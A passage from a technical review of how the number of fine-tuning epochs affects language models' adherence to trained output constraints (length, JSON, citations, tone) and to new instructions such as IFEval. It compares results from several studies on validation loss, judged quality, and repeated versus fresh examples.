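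The source of the training responses matters. Schenke and Baumann made a second dataset by having the original Llama model answer the same questions, then adding the length of each answer to its prompt. The model trained on this dataset gave responses as similar in meaning to the reference responses as the original Llama's, while the model trained on ChatGPT's responses had moved closer to ChatGPT's. Llama could therefore learn to control length without changing how it answered, and the shift came from imitating another model's text. A developer who sees quality shift during constraint training should check whether the training responses came from another model before blaming the constraint or the number of epochs.

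Self-generated data also had a drawback, since the model trained on it missed the length target by a wider margin. Schenke and Baumann still recommend it when a developer needs to preserve the original model's behavior. Responses from a stronger model may be preferable if the aim is to teach better answers along with length control.

Length control did not transfer freely to new lengths in either study. When Schenke and Baumann asked their ChatGPT-trained model for exactly 10 characters, well below the lengths in its training data, it wrote 74. Their models also failed on word counts, although they had learned to control characters and letters. Song and colleagues trained Phi-2 on dialogue replies that averaged about 12 words, then tested it on 130-word targets. The version with the target only in the prompt missed by 18.5 words, while the version with the countdown missed by 2.1. Good length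 control on familiar targets can therefore rest on different abilities, and the difference shows only when models are tested on new targets.

Later research supports the idea that keeping count is the difficult part. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) compared three models' estimates of their own response lengths with the true lengths. The errors grew as responses got longer, and in the Qwen3 family, the models that estimated length better also controlled it better. Llama 3.1 8B estimated and controlled length better in words than in tokens. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, the prompt gives the model counting rules and the model writes countdown markers as it generates, which greatly improves exact length control without fine-tuning. If models miss length targets because they lack a counter, adding one may improve adherence more than several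 extra epochs would.

Newer models also make smaller length errors before any fine-tuning than the models in these experiments did. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash missed requested word counts by 7.5% to 11.9% on average, with no fine-tuning and about two attempts per passage. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar error after its first epoch, although the lengths and units were different. A model that starts with an error of 10% instead of 108% has much less to gain from the first epoch, and its error curve may have a different shape.

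### Schemas, citations and tone

A fixed format can be much quicker to learn. In *ProfVLM*, Bianchi, Staiano and Liotta (2025) trained a small model to watch videos of people playing sports, cooking, dancing or making music, and to give a skill level, from novice to late expert, and a short commentary for each. They checked whether the output was valid JSON with both required fields. Before fine-tuning, no outputs passed. After one epoch, 100% passed for the skill level and 96.7% for the commentary, and after six epochs both figures were 100%.

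There were 4,238 training examples in batches of 32, so the first epoch took only about 133 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up throughout. The model did learn the format quickly, but its starting score of zero is a misleading measure of obedience because the prompt never mentioned the format. A model asked for JSON in the prompt would probably have started well above zero. The experiment measures how fast a model learns a pattern that every example shares.

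Correct format is also a poor guide to correct content here. The final model met the schema every time but chose the right skill level for only 48.2% of the videos. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on one commentary per video gave 40.7% accuracy, compared with 45.0% for training on the skill level alone. They suggest that the commentary dominates the loss because it contains roughly 35 times as many tokens as the label. Training for more epochs on the same examples would not change that imbalance.

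Citations are harder to learn because a model must choose the right source as well as the right format. In *WikiGenBench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from retrieved documents, with a citation for every sentence and a marked heading for every section. They fine-tuned four models, now several generations old, on 1,011 articles written by GPT-4 and tested them on 309 other topics. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences that a separate model judged to be supported by at least one of their citations, and had GPT-4 grade fluency from 0 to 5.

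| Model and measure | Before training | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, citation recall | 15.9% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, fluency | 3.87 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.09 |
| Llama 2 13B, citation recall | 8.9% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 27.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, fluency | 3.97 | 4.05 | 4.18 | 4.22 |
| Vicuna 7B, citation recall | 4.4% | 18.3% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, fluency | 4.06 | 3.69 | 3.93 | 3.72 |
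| Vicuna 13B, citation recall | 11.0% | 28.0% | 27.7% | 29.6% |
| Vicuna 13B, fluency | 4.18 | 3.90 | 4.02 | 4.07 |

The two larger models made nearly all of their citation gains in the first epoch. The two smaller ones took longer but had almost caught up by the tenth. All four still scored far below GPT-4, whose articles scored 46.7%. After ten epochs of training on GPT-4's articles, the models had learned to cite the way GPT-4 does, but not to find evidence as well.

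The same training made the section headings much worse. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade them, again from 0 to 5. Llama 2 13B fell from 2.39 to 0.09 after one epoch and recovered only to 0.17 by the tenth. The other three models also dropped sharply, to below 0.5 after the first epoch, and none later rose above 0.8. GPT-4's articles scored 2.88, so the models were supposedly learning from good headings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to headings in the wrong format. A fault in how the training text was prepared could explain it, since models of different families failed at once. A study that tracked only citations would have missed this decline and reported a clear success.

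Tone is a vaguer requirement, but Marquardt and Brule (2025) scored it with a program in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*. They wanted conversational answers for a voice assistant, and counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which rewards short sentences and short words. They trained Llama 3.2 1B for five epochs on 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 examples, with different learning rates and LoRA ranks.

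With 100 examples, the best configuration gave conversational answers 95.1% of the time, up from about 22% before training. Five epochs on 100 examples amount to about 20 updates at an effective batch size of 32. Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations passed 90% with 100 examples, but in their detailed results for the 1B model, only three of 18 did. All three used the highest learning rate and stored the frozen weights as 8-bit integers. With 8-bit weights and the lowest learning rate, the figure was between 23% and 32% with 100 examples and at least 91% with 1,000.

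Every model was trained for five epochs, so these results don't show how performance changes with the number of epochs. Moving from 100 to 1,000 examples increased both the variety of the data and the number of updates. Some of the 100-example models had probably not trained long enough, and more epochs might have fixed that. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer training from the effect of more varied examples.

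The results also show that a plateau may reflect only poor training settings, not a limit on how well the model can learn the constraint. With 16-bit weights, a LoRA rank of 32 and the lowest learning rate, the share of conversational answers was 43.2% with 1,000 examples, 42.6% with 5,000 and 46.1% with 9,000. At ten times that learning rate, the same model reached 96.4% with 9,000 examples.

### When each kind of constraint levels off

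| Study | Trained constraint | Examples per epoch | Where adherence levels off | Quality scored at several epochs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | JSON with two fields | 4,238 | Almost complete after 1 epoch | No |
| Schenke and Baumann | Length in four units | 128,000 | Mostly after 1 epoch, with small gains after 3 | No |
| Song and colleagues | Exact word count | Four full datasets | Best at 2 to 4 epochs, then slightly worse | Yes, ROUGE-L |
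| Zhang and colleagues | Supported citations | 1,011 | After 1 epoch for 13B models, about 5 for 7B | Yes, several measures |
| Khalifa and colleagues | The word "amazing" | About 4,100 | Still rising after validation loss reached its minimum | No |
| Marquardt and Brule | Conversational tone | 100 to 9,000 | Not tested by epoch; about 1,000 examples at good settings | No |

Adherence to the schema levels off soonest, probably because the schema gives the model few places to go wrong and requires the same fields in every example. With so few places, even a moderate error rate allows high adherence by the $(1-e)^n$ calculation. A length target changes from one prompt to the next, so the model has to adjust to the number and track its progress towards it. Citations require a new decision at every sentence, and the right decision depends on the documents.

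The comparison is rough because epochs differ in size. One epoch in Schenke and Baumann's experiment covered about 30 times as many examples as one in Bianchi and colleagues' and over 100 times as many as one in Zhang and colleagues'. Models learned the schema in about 133 updates and the conversational tone, under the best settings, in about 20. Length control needed far more training than either, even though its curve also bends after the first epoch. The scores also differ, since the JSON score can't exceed 100%, whereas average length error can always shrink a little further.

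The size of the first gain is probably more useful to a developer than the exact epoch at which adherence peaks. The first one or two epochs brought almost all of the improvement in every experiment that scored adherence after each epoch, except the oldest one and the smaller models in the citation study. Those exceptions were also the cases with small training sets and a constraint that was hard to learn. A developer with 500 examples of a difficult constraint may well need more than two epochs, and can't infer the right number from a run on 128,000 examples.

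### Whether quality falls as adherence rises

Neither of the two studies that scored both adherence and quality at several epochs found the pattern expected from a simple trade-off, in which quality falls for as long as adherence rises. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, length error and ROUGE-L improved together, were best over the same range of epochs and then worsened together. This looks more like ordinary overfitting than a trade-off, and stopping early would have helped both.

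In the Wikipedia experiment, fluency dropped in three of the four models during the first epoch, while citations improved. Fluency then recovered by the fifth epoch, and citation recall held steady or kept rising. Zhang and colleagues write that most models ended up more fluent than they began, but their figures show this only for the two Llama 2 models. Vicuna 13B remained slightly below its starting point. The early drop may have little to do with citations, since the models were also learning to write in GPT-4's style and to produce longer articles.

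Vicuna 7B came closest to showing a trade-off between adherence and quality. Between the fifth and tenth epochs, its fluency fell from 3.93 to 3.72 and its informativeness from 3.21 to 2.99, while citation recall rose by about one percentage point. Its articles grew from about 1,110 words to 1,445. When Zhang and colleagues weighted sentences by length, the share of text with a supporting citation fell from 24.7% to 18.0%. Whether adherence was still rising therefore depends on whether one counts sentences or words. On either measure, five epochs would have been better for this model, which was the only one of the four to get clearly worse after that.

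Metrics that measure overlap with a reference may not reflect the damage that a constraint causes. Song and colleagues trained some versions of their model to stop as soon as the countdown reached zero. These versions had the lowest length error on most datasets, but the researchers found responses that broke off abruptly when they read the outputs. Asked for an 18-word reply about hotels, the model wrote exactly 18 words by ending with a stray "Any?" It also recommended a guesthouse to a user who had ruled guesthouses out. The versions that stopped at zero had practically the same ROUGE-L scores as versions that finished their sentences.

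A length target can raise the overlap score while the writing gets worse, because a response of the same length as the reference is more likely to match it. When Song and colleagues trained BLOOM-3B on everyday dialogue, adding the target to the prompt raised ROUGE-L from 0.29 to 0.32, but the coherence score assigned by GPT-4 fell from 4.26 to 3.69 out of 5. An epoch curve based on ROUGE-L alone would have wrongly shown the writing improving.

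Similarity scores based on meaning have related problems. Schenke and Baumann's model gave flight speeds for a swallow that ranged from 25 to 100 miles per hour, sometimes within one response, and they acknowledge that their similarity score doesn't capture such errors well. Bianchi and colleagues present one of their model's climbing commentaries as a high-quality example, with a similarity score of 87.14 out of 100, although it describes the climber as "putting down into the net so he could come out of his feet". Their low-quality example scored 82.87. With scores this close together, a serious decline between two epochs could change the score very little. *LARFT* (2026), a more recent study of length training, supplements ROUGE-L with tests of knowledge, mathematics and general instruction following. These tests would at least catch a broad loss of ability.

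Small differences between epochs are also hard to distinguish from chance. The curves appear to come from one training run per setting, so another random seed might move the peak by an epoch or two. Where researchers tested only a few checkpoints, the peak could lie anywhere between them. The published scores are therefore not enough to determine whether Vicuna 7B peaked after three, five or eight epochs.

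Marquardt and Brule's results give a rough idea of the noise from scoring alone. They tested the untrained 1B model nine times with 8-bit weights, once for each combination of learning rate and LoRA rank, although neither setting can affect a model before training. On the same 1,000 questions, the share of conversational answers ranged from 21.6% to 22.6%. Different questions or a new training run would add more variation. A jump from 22% to 95% is far larger than this one-point spread, but a one-point difference between two late epochs could be due to scoring noise.

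## Epoch sweeps that score the whole response and new constraints

The experiments described so far scored one trained constraint at a time, sometimes along with a rough measure of quality. Other researchers have varied the number of epochs and had people or an LLM judge score the whole response. Their training sets taught a general style of answering or a complete task, so a higher score could mean better content, closer adherence to the prompt's requirements, or both. One team also tested its models on constraints from outside the training task, and repetition looks much worse in those results than in the quality scores.

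### Quality that improves while validation loss gets worse

The earliest well-known report is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on example responses to about 13,000 prompts. The models overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but more epochs still improved human labelers' ratings of the responses and the scores from a reward model trained to predict the labelers' preferences. The team therefore used the reward model, not the loss, to pick its final SFT model.

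For its main evaluations, the team had labelers grade overall quality from 1 to 7 and separately mark whether a response satisfied the constraints in its instruction, such as a two-paragraph limit. But the finding about epochs concerns overall preference, so we can't tell from it which of the two improved.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same divergence with far less data. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and tracked its perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. As perplexity rose, so did the helpfulness grades ChatGPT gave the model's responses. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Because the team had no automatic measure they trusted, they picked checkpoints by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development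 prompts.

ChatGPT's grading instructions make the LIMA result harder to interpret. The scale ran from 1 to 6, and a 6 required headings, bullet points or numbered lists. An insightful answer in plain paragraphs could therefore miss the top grade, and a model could gain a point just by learning to format more heavily. The perplexity measure is also flawed because only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange. Perplexity on Stack Exchange answers might rise partly because the model was adapting to the style of the other 600.

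*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that a judge's scores can rise over epochs without responses getting longer. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples with unusually long responses, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten to improve their style and detail. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo kept improving over the epochs on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses 805 instructions and an LLM judge. After the early stage of training, the model's responses also got shorter, so a preference for long responses can't explain the later gains. The paper does not plot held-out loss alongside the win rate, so it supports only the improvement in judged quality, which is half of the pattern seen in InstructGPT and LIMA.

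Validation loss can rise while a model's top choices stay the same, which explains why quality might hold steady in later epochs, but not why it would improve. Quality most likely improved because these models had not yet trained for long. LIMA used batches of 32, so an epoch was 32 updates, and the hand-picked checkpoints came after roughly 160 to 320 updates. The runs on 1,000 examples in *Long Is More for Alignment* used batches of 128, so they had eight updates per epoch and 120 in all. By comparison, a developer with 5,000 examples and a batch size of 16 passes 300 updates before the end of the first epoch.

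### Four customer tasks at one, two, four and eight epochs

The fullest comparison comes from Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models for other businesses. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models for one, two, four or eight epochs on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Each epoch count was a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They mainly used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and included Qwen3-1.7B to check the effect of model size.

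They tracked validation loss, a score from the customer's own evaluation of the task, and strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval. The task evaluations differ a good deal:

| Task | What the evaluation scores | Average response in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Share of responses that follow the instructions | 167 tokens |
| Leasing | Share that pass a check for critical errors | 219 tokens |
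| Security | Match between reported and expected findings | 998 tokens |
| Docs | Markup and writing, on a graded scale | 3,019 tokens |

In related tests of the same datasets, GPT-5.5 did the grading, on 200 held-out examples per task.

Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs for every combination of model, method and task, then rose through epoch eight. On the harder tasks it ended 40% to 120% above its minimum, and the 1.7B model overfitted more than the 8B models. O'Neill and colleagues report that the judge's task scores for the eight-epoch models were still at least as high as for the earlier ones, although a developer relying on validation loss would have stopped at two epochs.

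IFEval accuracy fell with more epochs in about half the combinations. The steepest published drop was for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on the support task, from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The untuned 8B model scored 0.78, which is high for a model with no instruction training, so "untuned" almost certainly means not yet trained on the customer's task. If so, the adherence it lost came from its original developers' training.

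The other half of the combinations is less reassuring than it might seem. O'Neill and colleagues write that IFEval stayed flat on the extraction tasks because it was already low. But an untuned model has the same IFEval score whichever task it is later trained on, so the score must have dropped in the first epoch or two of fine-tuning, leaving little room for it to fall further.

This also explains why O'Neill and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from fine-tuning the model at all, and that extra epochs only deepen it. The support run fits this conclusion badly, because accuracy fell by 5 points up to the second epoch and by 39 points after it. The conclusion may hold for the average of all the tasks, but a developer can't count on it for a task like support, where stopping at two epochs would have saved most of the model's ability to follow other instructions.

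At the same number of epochs, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the task itself, with a clear lead on leasing, but both methods lost similar amounts on IFEval. LoRA might have been expected to preserve more of the original model's behavior, because it trains a small addition instead of changing every weight.

### What the task judge measures

To create the customers' training data, a model drafted a response, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. Only passing responses went into the training set. Baseten then used the same evaluation to score the fine-tuned models, so responses score higher when they have the properties that every training example shares.

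O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the score as a measure of fit to the task as specified. The score is useful to a customer, who spent weeks building the evaluation with Baseten and presumably wants responses that pass it. It is weaker evidence of broader quality, because it would stay the same if later epochs made the responses stiffer or more repetitive and the evaluation had no criterion for that.

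The degree to which the score measures adherence varies by task. The support evaluation explicitly tests whether responses follow instructions, so a steady score there mostly means that adherence to trained constraints held up. The docs evaluation scores both a constraint, correct markup, and the quality of the writing. The security evaluation is the closest to a test of content, because a model has to report the right findings. The leasing evaluation falls in between, because a critical error could be a wrong fact or a forbidden statement. The published averages combine all of these.

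O'Neill and colleagues also describe the result in two ways. In their account of the sweep, they write that the task score "holds or rises through eight epochs", but in the introduction and conclusion they write that it "does not improve". Both descriptions would fit a curve that is flat for most combinations and rises for a few. Small gains would also be hard to detect, because with 200 responses and a pass rate around one half, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A customer with one fixed task has a reason to train for eight epochs if scores keep rising, but the extra passes only add cost and risk if scores are flat.

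The failure of validation loss here is also odd, because it had worked well elsewhere in the same project. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size over a single epoch, models with lower validation loss generally had better task scores, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88 depending on the model and method. A plausible explanation is that loss rises for different reasons in the two cases. With a badly chosen learning rate, the model hasn't learned the task, so its responses are worse. After eight epochs, it has learned the task but become too certain of particular wording, which the judge doesn't penalize.

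### A loss of quality or of adherence to new constraints

In the sweep, adherence to trained constraints held up, at least as measured by the task judges, but adherence to new constraints fell, often sharply. Nothing suggests that quality declined on the trained tasks, and there is little evidence about quality on other requests.

A low IFEval score does not by itself mean the answers are poor, since the test does not measure content. The strict prompt-level score also exaggerates the decline in adherence to individual constraints. For a prompt with two constraints and independent errors, a fall in accuracy from 0.73 to 0.34 means the rate of meeting each constraint falls from 85% to 58%. That 27-point decline is still serious, but it is smaller than the 39-point decline in the prompt-level score.

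Eight epochs on support replies could cause this in at least two ways. One is that the model may apply the trained format where it doesn't belong. The support responses average 167 tokens, a little over 100 words, so a model that keeps to that length would fail any IFEval prompt that asks for 300 words. The mT5 model that answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" after training on a different task made the same kind of mistake. A model with this problem might still be able to follow the constraints if something overrode the trained format.

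Alternatively, the model may rely less on instructions in general. The support prompts average about 5,500 tokens. If most of that text is the same standing instructions every time, a model can reproduce the training responses without using those instructions, and each further epoch would reinforce this. This would explain why the decline was steepest on the tasks with the heaviest instructions, which is otherwise surprising. Because the customers' data is private, outsiders can't check how much the prompts vary or whether they contained some of the IFEval constraints, in which case those constraints were not new to the model.

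O'Neill and colleagues report only the overall score, but a breakdown by constraint type would help separate the two explanations. Failures concentrated on minimum lengths and unfamiliar formats would point to a habit, while failures across every type would point to neglect of the prompt.

Some evidence from LIMA suggests that the content of the training set matters at least as much as the number of passes. An early version of the model often failed when users specified the structure of an answer. Zhou and colleagues added six examples with varied formatting requirements, and the model then handled structures that none of the examples contained, including a marketing plan with five required parts. They tried only a few questions, so the result shows that the model can generalize this way, but not how reliably. Still, it fits the idea that a model trained on uniform instructions learns to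 repeat a pattern, and that varying the instructions teaches it to follow the prompt instead.

O'Neill and colleagues also scored each model on the other three customers' tasks, which is the sweep's closest test of quality on new requests. After eight epochs, averaged over models and methods, fine-tuning had raised the score on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security. It barely changed the score for leasing, where the untuned models already did well. Every score on an untrained task fell, by between 0.05 and 0.44, with the largest drops on the leasing evaluation.

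These drops are too large to ignore, but they are ambiguous in the same way as the gains. A model trained on security findings might fail the leasing check because it reasons worse about leases, or because it presents a good answer as a list of findings. The published comparison is only between the untuned model and the model trained longest. It therefore measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and repetition, and most of the decline could have happened in the first epoch.

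Another result hints at a trade-off between performance on the trained task and adherence to new constraints. O'Neill and colleagues estimated how sharply small random changes to each model's weights would raise its loss. In the epoch sweep, more sensitive models tended to score higher on the trained task (a correlation of 0.34) and lower on IFEval (−0.19, after controlling for differences in loss). Both correlations are weak and do not establish a mechanism.

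### Larger training sets

If validation loss is lowest after two epochs on 5,000 examples, a larger dataset might support more epochs. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with LoRA, training the two 8B models on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for one, two or four epochs. They left out the support task, where IFEval scores had fallen most.

Four epochs gave a higher validation loss than the better of one and two epochs in all 12 combinations of model, task and dataset size, so more data did not make longer training worthwhile by this measure. In five of the six combinations of model and task, two epochs on 15,000 examples gave the lowest loss.

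Fresh examples also reduced validation loss more than repeated ones. When the researchers replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with half as many passes over 10,000, keeping the total processed the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9%. However, no runs of one, two or four epochs on these two dataset sizes process the same total number of examples. The comparisons must therefore have matched the number of epochs, which gave the larger dataset 50% more training, so the 5.9% drop can't be attributed to fresh examples alone.

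The follow-up agrees with the main sweep on adherence to new constraints. IFEval accuracy fell between one and four epochs in ten of the 12 combinations, by 0.15 on average. Each score comes from only 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the change in any one combination could easily be noise. The consistency across combinations is harder to dismiss as noise, because ten or more falls out of 12 would happen only about 2% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. However, the combinations share models and probably prompts, so they are not fully independent. The trained-task scores, also from 50 examples each, sometimes peaked at four epochs, and O'Neill and colleagues sensibly interpreted only their direction.

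They conclude that more examples and fewer repeats would have kept more of the general ability to follow instructions. That may be right, but their matched comparisons are for validation loss, and the IFEval comparison between one and four epochs doesn't separate repetition from extra updates. Showing that repetition itself harms adherence to new constraints would require comparing IFEval scores between, say, four epochs on 5,000 examples and two on 10,000, because twice as many fresh examples of the same narrow task might do just as much harm.

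### A constant learning rate

A single extra run gives a reason to doubt that the number of passes is the whole story. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs without lowering the learning rate, and compared it with a run that used the normal decay:

| Eight epochs on the support task | Validation loss | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying learning rate | 0.14 | 0.39 |
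| Constant learning rate | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Both models trained on every example eight times. The one with the constant learning rate lost far more of its ability to follow new constraints and also scored lower on the support task. A cosine schedule, which Baseten used in its main experiments, averages about half its peak rate over a run, so the steps in the constant-rate run added up to roughly twice as much. The damage seems to depend on how far training moves the weights as well as how often it repeats the data.

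Validation loss was slightly lower for the worse model, so a developer who relied on loss alone would have chosen the model that met all the constraints in 15% of IFEval prompts over the one that met them all in 39%.

This is one run on one task, and O'Neill and colleagues treat it as only indicative. They do not state whether it used LoRA or full fine-tuning, but LoRA is more likely because the 0.39 for the decaying schedule doesn't match the 0.34 they report for full fine-tuning. If the result holds up, a checkpoint saved after the second of eight epochs, while the learning rate is still high, may follow new constraints worse than a model from a complete two-epoch run.

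### The same division in mathematics

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found a similar division between trained and untrained tasks, using a wider range of epochs and no LLM judge. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model, trained it further on mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Separate fine-tuning runs lasted 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs. On two sets of mathematics problems, scores rose until about eight epochs, then levelled off. On tests of code, logic, tables and common sense, scores peaked at two to four epochs, then declined.

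These scores measure correct answers and don't directly measure adherence to output constraints. Qi and colleagues list instruction following among the areas they did not explore. The model was also weak, solving only about 13% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt after one epoch. The curves are similar in shape to Baseten's, in that performance on the trained task held up over many passes while something outside it got worse.

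The decline probably begins at different epochs because the models had different abilities before SFT. The model in *EvoLM* had no earlier instruction training, so its first few epochs taught it to answer questions at all, which helps on any test. Baseten's 8B models could already follow instructions well. Training on 5,000 support replies could only weaken their general abilities, and their IFEval scores were below the untuned level by the second epoch.

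Qi and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 50,000 to 400,000, training for one epoch each time. Mathematics scores rose steadily, but scores on the other tests fluctuated and sometimes fell, even though the model never saw an example twice. One epoch on 400,000 examples takes as many updates as four epochs on 100,000. Some of the decline outside the trained task must therefore come from the amount of narrow training rather than from repeated examples, a possibility that Baseten's IFEval results don't rule out.

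Validation loss was a poor guide in this project too. Across the fine-tuned models, validation perplexity had almost no correlation with the share of problems solved. Scores from an eight-billion-parameter reward model correlated much more strongly, at about 0.62 to 0.84 on most of the tests. Ouyang and colleagues had relied on a reward model for the same purpose three years earlier.

In a side experiment, Qi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on 40 billion tokens with a full learning-rate schedule to a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. After identical fine-tuning, the model with the full schedule solved 18% of the easiest mathematics problems within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9%. The learning rate may not have exactly the same effect in fine-tuning as in pretraining. But LIMA's graded checkpoints came from runs in which the learning rate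 was still falling, so part of the improvement that Zhou and colleagues saw in later epochs may have come from the lower learning rate rather than the repeated examples.

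## Repeated examples against fresh examples

The epoch sweeps by O'Neill and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues don't show whether models change in later epochs because the examples repeat or because training lasts longer. Comparing runs with the same number of updates, such as one epoch on 8,000 examples and eight epochs on 1,000, can distinguish between these explanations.

This comparison can help a developer decide whether to pay for more data. A developer with 500 examples and no budget for more can only train longer or stop. O'Neill and colleagues found that fresh examples gave lower validation loss than repeated ones in every comparison, but they didn't compare the two on constraint adherence. The largest studies with a fixed number of training updates use reasoning examples, whose responses contain step-by-step reasoning before the answer, often thousands of tokens long.

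### The same budget spent on one epoch or on 128

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Their examples came from the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data and covered mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general conversation. They drew nested subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples and trained for up to 256 epochs. They used a batch size of one and capped training at 51,200 updates, so the largest subset got a single pass.

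They tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They also measured each model's memorization of the training data as the share of response tokens in the training examples that the model ranked as the most likely next token. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests, with memorization in parentheses.

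| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% (78.8%) | 18.9% (79.4%) | 16.2% (81.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

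Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled by 16 epochs and then stayed flat, even as the number of different examples fell from 3,200 to 400. But Qwen3-8B lost seven points between 16 and 128 epochs, and Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its best score at high epoch counts.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until the model has almost fully memorized its training examples. This works for the two larger models. The 4B model performed best at 96.1% memorization and had lost 3.4 points by 99.9%, so a developer with a small model should probably stop somewhat earlier.

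They chose each model's learning rate by testing several on the one-epoch run, then used the best one for every run. This favors fresh data, so the advantage of repetition may be larger than it appears in the table. It also makes the declines harder to interpret, since a rate that suits one pass could be too high for 128. The 4B model, which declined most, had the highest rate of the three.

A second experiment is closer to the choice developers face when they have a fixed set of examples. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. With 1,600 examples, increasing training from 4 epochs to 16 raised average accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%. With 800 examples, increasing training from 8 epochs to 32 raised average accuracy from 25.4% to 30.1%.

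Fresh examples still helped in this experiment, provided that training repeated them often enough and the solutions were good. At 16 epochs, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the solutions, the same increase raised it by only 0.2 percentage points.

Kopiczko and colleagues also checked whether repetition made the model forget other things. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, many epochs on 200 examples did less damage than one epoch on larger sets. But they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The model never wrote a response, so the scores don't show whether it still followed word limits or formats. Since the training data included precise instruction following, an IFEval score for each run would have been a natural addition.

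### How much of the gain comes from finishing the response

Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses after one epoch and about 89% after 32 epochs. The rest reached the 30,000-token limit, although Kopiczko and colleagues had removed every training example longer than 10,000 tokens. An unfinished response contains no final answer, so it scores zero.

Stopping and stating a final answer is an output convention that the training examples share, and the test prompts also asked for the answer in a box. Part of what the table reports as accuracy is therefore adherence to a trained constraint. An appendix to the paper separates the two for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, with four responses to each of 198 questions:

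| Epochs | Responses finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The last column is the product of the other two. If accuracy among finished responses had stayed at 43.0%, the higher finishing rate alone would have raised overall accuracy to 42.4%, slightly more than the 40.0% the model reached. The higher finishing rate therefore accounts for the whole gain on GPQA. The overall figures here are higher than those in the paper's main results, which give 34.0% for 16 epochs, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

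Repetition may have taught the model more than form. The one-epoch model probably finished mostly on easier questions. If so, the 16-epoch model improved in reasoning, because it matched that accuracy on nearly all questions. It finished 537 more responses and got 212 more right, which is 39% of the additional responses and well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The AIME results support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, the share that Olmo3-7B solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 46.7% after one epoch to 80.0% after 16 epochs. If the one-epoch model had finished a random 24% of its attempts, it would have finished at least one on about 99% of the problems. Unfinished attempts therefore can't explain a gap this large unless they were concentrated on particular problems, presumably the hard ones.

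Too little training on endings is also unlikely to explain the one-epoch model's trouble stopping, since every run with the full budget trained on 51,200 endings, whether from 51,200 different examples or from 400 repeated ones. More plausibly, the model's responses went off track partway through and never reached a natural place to end.

Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, it scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for a model trained on correct solutions, and the two models scored similarly on AIME. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have helped. Still, the result fits the idea that repetition mainly taught the model how to reason at length and reach an end.

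### New constraints during reasoning training

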